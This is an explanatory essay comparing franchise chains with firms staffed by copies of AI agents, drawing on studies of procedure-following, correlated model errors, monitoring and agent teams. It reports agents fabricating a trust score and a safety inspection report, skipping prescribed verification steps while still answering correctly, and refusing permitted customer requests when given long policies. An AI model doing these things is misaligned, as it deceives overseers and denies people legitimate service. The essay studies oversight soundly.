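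### What copying preserves

A new restaurant outlet starts without some of the chain's know-how, because the manual leaves things out and the crew needs weeks of practice. An AI company can copy the trained worker as well as the manual. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines companies staffed entirely by AI systems as capable as people. Such a company could copy its best engineer, along with that engineer's tacit knowledge, or a whole team that had worked well together. Patel takes up a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why outstanding companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that companies consist of people, who can't be copied.

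This would be an advantage. Winter and Szulanski recommended copying a working shop because it contains useful things nobody has noticed, and a copied model likewise contains whatever the original learned. But Patel is describing future systems, and is only 25 per cent sure that his essay is roughly right.

Today's copies start out identical, then diverge as each builds up its own conversations and notes. They can also lose track of different things, as the agent at Andon Market did with its staff handbook. Even copies given the same text may act differently. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave a small model, Ministral 3 8B, the same written procedure for many cases and counted the different sequences of tools it used (tools are programs an agent can call to look something up or take an action). They found 44 sequences for one procedure. Some of this variation was appropriate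 because different cases can need different steps, but a supervisor could hardly have predicted what the next copy would do.

### Right answers by the wrong steps

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, was an early test of whether agents can follow business procedures. A model wrote ten procedures for jobs such as registering patients and classifying dangerous goods, and human experts checked them. The agent received a procedure, the details of a case and a set of tools that returned prepared results. Two kinds of agent, both running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, got 27 and 48 per cent of about 1,800 cases right. For one procedure, the agent had 25 tools but needed only five in each case, and it used at least one wrong tool every time. When a tool for scoring users' trustworthiness failed, the agent sometimes made up a score.

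Newer models do much better. In the summer of 2026, Schabert and Peters ran four openly available models on an expanded version of the test with clearer procedures. The best, Kimi K2.5, gave the right answer and broadly followed the procedure in 85.5 per cent of cases.

A right answer doesn't show that an agent followed the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, gave seven recent models tasks that required two to 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic under names such as "tool_a", so a model could not answer from memory. A program compared the record of calls with the rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94 per cent of the answers right but passed only 15 per cent of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on those checks, passing 69 per cent, but got only 43 per cent of the answers right.

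All seven models were weakest at following steps in order. Elkoussy and Perez think the models were taking shortcuts, for example by making several calls at once when the procedure required them one at a time. That may be harmless in arithmetic, but it matters a great deal when the order is the safeguard, as when a manager has to approve a refund before the agent pays it.

A company can at least see such shortcuts, because it can record every tool call. The record has to come from the tools, because an agent's own account may be false. One of Andon Labs' agents invented an entire safety inspection report. The company also has to decide which departures from the procedures matter, or it will collect thousands of violations as trivial as a dirty cart wheel.

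### Releasing one step at a time

Schabert and Peters also tested a way of making agents follow the steps. In half of their 15,475 trials, roughly, the agent had the whole procedure from the start. In the others, a server released one instruction at a time and waited for the agent to report that it had finished. The researchers counted an agent as following the procedure if it used at least half of the tools the case called for:

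| Model | Followed the procedure: whole text | Followed the procedure: one step at a time | Followed it and answered correctly: whole text | Followed it and answered correctly: one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% |

The most striking change was in a procedure for verifying businesses. When the models were given the whole text at once, they reached 31 to 49 per cent of their correct answers, depending on the model, without making the prescribed checks. Giving them one step at a time cut this to between 0 and 8 per cent. The difference would matter to a bank that has to prove it checked its customers, even if every answer was right.

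The method made each case two to three times as expensive, and the three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers overall. Agents that couldn't look ahead did worse when the right step depended on what came later. On a procedure for classifying videos, the share of cases in which the agents followed the steps and answered correctly fell by about 22 percentage points.

Requiring only half the expected tools is also a lenient standard. When the standard was every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 followed the procedure slightly less often if they saw one step at a time. Schabert and Peters could not determine which standard was fairer, because the test doesn't list the tools each case requires.

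Writing the procedures more clearly, with exact tool names, numerical limits and words such as "MUST", also helped. DeepSeek V3.2's correct answers rose from 61 to 83 per cent, but the share of those answers it reached without following the procedure also rose, from 0.3 to 5.1 per cent. Exact instructions for deciding a case apparently also make the result easier to guess.

### Rules that block permitted work

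Giving an agent more rules can make it refuse things the rules allow. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, tested this with customer-service tasks from banks, hotels, libraries and four other settings, some permitted by company policy and some forbidden. Without the policy in its instructions, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91 per cent of the permitted tasks and blocked 32 per cent of the forbidden ones. With the policy, it blocked 94 per cent of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64 per cent of the permitted ones.

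Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the work. If 900 of every 1,000 requests are permitted, adding the policy prevents 62 violations but leaves 243 more legitimate customers without what they asked for, about four for each violation prevented. A bank might accept this for large transfers, but it would make no sense for library renewals.

The problem grew with the length of the policy. The agent completed 87 per cent of permitted tasks with the fewest rules and 18 per cent with ten or more. A restaurant manual has far more than ten rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and current models may well do better, but the study doesn't test them on this.

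Xiao and colleagues had more success with an ordinary program that checked each tool call against the rules before it ran. With this check, the agent completed 90 per cent of permitted tasks, and the program blocked 98 per cent of forbidden ones. A second language model doing the same job blocked just as many forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24 per cent of permitted ones. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software the program was developed from, so an independent test would be useful. The result is still plausible, because an automatic check, like a timer on a grill, doesn't rely on anyone remembering the rule.

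Such a program can enforce only rules it can check from the record, such as a limit on refunds. It may also give too much weight to petty rules. The program flagged 97 to 99 per cent of the successful conversations recorded from an older model, Claude 3.7, for breaking a rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn, which few customers would have minded.

### One good try and sixteen

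An agent that usually does a task correctly may not do so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. But when they tried each question four times, they got all 16 answers in a group right for only 86 per cent of the groups.

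The researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to how often agents fail at ordinary work, but the pattern of failures is more useful. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on one try and 97.9 per cent on at least one of four tries. If its mistakes had fallen at random, the second figure would have been close to 100 per cent, but the model got nearly the same questions wrong every time.

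Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. An occasional mistake is like a cook's lapse, and repeated inspections will show how common it is. A question the model always gets wrong is more like the two-minute cooking rule at Jack in the Box. Every copy will get the question wrong, so an inspector learns nothing more by checking another copy.

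### A hundred outlets that can fail together

Suppose a company has 100 outlets, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given week. The expected number of failures is one a week, whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly number is √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 1, and five or more outlets fail in about one week in 300. If all the outlets fail together, the standard deviation is 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, because no outlets fail in 99 weeks out of 100 and all of them fail in the remaining week.

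Most real cases lie somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between failures at any two outlets, the variance is 0.99 × (1 + 99ρ), and the 100 outlets provide as much information as 100/(1 + 99ρ) independent ones:

| Correlation between outlets' failures (ρ) | Standard deviation of weekly failures | Equivalent number of independent outlets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
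| 1 | 9.9 | 1 |

Even a fairly low correlation between failures makes a large number of copies much less informative than it looks. If outlets fail independently, a year without failures is excellent evidence that they are safe, because a 1 per cent risk would have produced about 52 failures. If they all fail together, the year contains only 52 separate trials, and the same risk has a 59 per cent chance of producing no failures. Correlation also leaves less help available when something goes wrong. A restaurant with a broken freezer can borrow space from another one nearby, but if every copy of an agent has failed, none can take over.

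Shared faults are easier to find, however, because the company can look for them in a single copy by testing it in many situations. Suppose the agent always mishandles a certain kind of request, which makes up one request in 100. Testing one copy on 300 different requests has a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault, while testing 300 copies on the same request has a 1 per cent chance. McDonald's has to spread its visits over thousands of kitchens because each kitchen has its own faults. An AI company should still sample its copies in use, since their notes and surroundings differ, but it can do much of its inspection before any copy starts work.

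### Checking one model with another

If copies of one model share its mistakes, using a different model as the inspector helps less than a company might hope, because different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

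In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula used for the outlets, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, but the newer models tested in *Humanity's First Exam* show a similar pattern. On one of that exam's questions, about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three.

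Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false statement. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false statements, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 10 per cent of false statements. If their errors are independent, both would accept 1 per cent of false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 per cent, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0 per cent.

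Those two correlations come from the study itself, which read the models' internal activity to compare pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. Both models accepted the same false statement 8.9 per cent of the time in pairs from different families and 9.8 per cent in pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse. A company choosing an inspector should care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

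Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The inspector asks each model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them. The check misses settled false beliefs, though, because a model that gets both questions wrong is still consistent. To catch those, a company needs a different kind of check, such as a calculation, a delivery receipt or a person looking at the shelf.

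### Changing instructions in stages

Eight months after Washington's new cooking temperature rule, Jack in the Box restaurants still weren't following it. An AI company can change the instructions of every copy in seconds, which is very useful when the change is right, but a bad instruction reaches every customer just as quickly.

The obvious precaution is to give new instructions to a few copies first. Suppose 100 copies each handle 100 requests a day, and a new instruction causes a harmful mistake in one request in 1,000. All 100 copies together would make about ten of these mistakes a day, while five copies would make about one every two days. A trial with five copies would therefore have to run for six days to have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one mistake.

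The trial helps because the company takes time to notice mistakes. If customers take three days to complain, a change to all 100 copies causes about 30 more mistakes before the first complaint arrives, while a change to five copies causes one or two. If the company noticed every mistake immediately, the trial would prevent very little harm, because the company could withdraw the instruction after the first mistake with or without a trial. A company should therefore roll out changes slowly when harm is slow to appear, as it was with the contaminated hamburgers.

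The trial also has to include the situations in which the instruction might fail. A trial on five copies in quiet shops will miss problems that occur only on a busy Saturday, and one that ends on the 20th will miss faults in the month-end accounts. If the company picks the copies at random, it can compare them fairly with the other 95. McDonald's could not make such a comparison for its PACE inspections because it began them everywhere on the same day.

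While new instructions are being introduced in stages, two customers may get different answers to the same question, and copies that work together may follow conflicting rules. Staging also doesn't protect against a fault that the old and new instructions share. An urgent correction, such as an order to stop selling contaminated onions, should go to every copy at once.

### Ideas from local variation

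Lou Groen, who invented the Filet-O-Fish, stood to keep much of the profit from better Friday sales. A copy of an agent might also notice weak sales, but it has no profit of its own to protect. Its departures from the procedure are mostly not experiments, because when a model carries out the same procedure in dozens of ways, nobody has chosen the variations or compared their results.

An AI company can organise the experiments itself, and more easily than a franchisor can. Mail Boxes Etc. had too few countries to test each of the 335 steps in its plan. With 3,350 copies of an agent, a company could leave out each step in ten of them, though it would need more copies to detect small effects. Patel expects a central AI to learn from everything its copies see, including their lucky mistakes. That would solve the problem pizza shops with different owners had learning from one another, but Patel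 presents it as a possibility, not a result.

Ordinary records can reveal bad rules. In Schabert and Peters' pilot runs, agents working one step at a time did unusually badly on a customer-service procedure. The step records showed that this was because the procedure told agents to consider passing a case to someone else before checking whether they had already solved it. Another agent reordered the steps in under a minute, and the gap between these agents and those that had the whole text shrank from 14 points to 4.

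One warehouse procedure relied on a faulty barcode tool, so agents that followed the steps correctly got the wrong answer in 41 per cent of cases. Agents that skipped the tool scored better, much as the shift leader in Arlington served safer hamburgers by ignoring the timer. A company that forced every copy to follow the procedure would have got worse results despite perfect compliance.

### Sanctions and responsibility

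Unlike a franchisee, a copy of an agent doesn't keep the profits left after expenses, and it has no future profits to lose if the company shuts it down. The company therefore can't rely on the threat of termination, and it doesn't have to pay the copy a premium to make that threat effective.

The company has to act on the behaviour directly. Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of enforcing their rules. When a program blocked a wrong call with a warning but let the agent go ahead if it insisted, five of the seven models followed the procedure better. When the program ended the run after repeated violations, three of the seven did worse than they had with warnings or with no enforcement, because they had no chance to recover.

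They also retrained a small model, rewarding it for following the procedure as well as for correct answers. Its share of correct answers on the full test rose from 13 to 57 per cent, and its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. Retraining can improve every later copy, while dismissing a franchisee improves one restaurant and perhaps makes a few other franchisees more careful.

Even workers with no conflicting interests can leave important things undone, and this could be true of AI copies too. Patel argues that a company staffed by copies would have no principal-agent problem, because none of them would be pursuing a goal of its own. He makes an exception for shareholders, who would know far less than the AI systems running the company.

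*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The single agent and the team each had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both.

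With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

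On the sepsis task, the agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm if they found it. Each agent kept to its own part, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. This statistically accounted for most of the gap, though the researchers relied on another Claude model to identify it in the records.

Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Averaged over the five models, a written safety specification from the manager raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 15 percentage points. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised it by 26 points. Doing both raised it by 32 points, more than the 24-point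 gap between the team and a single agent.

The document made the agents more cautious but did not make them test more. The lead did the testing the others had left undone, and it had the power to act, which the shift leader in Arlington lacked. But the lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team, so it would presumably miss any mistake they all shared, as Claudius's manager did in Project Vend.
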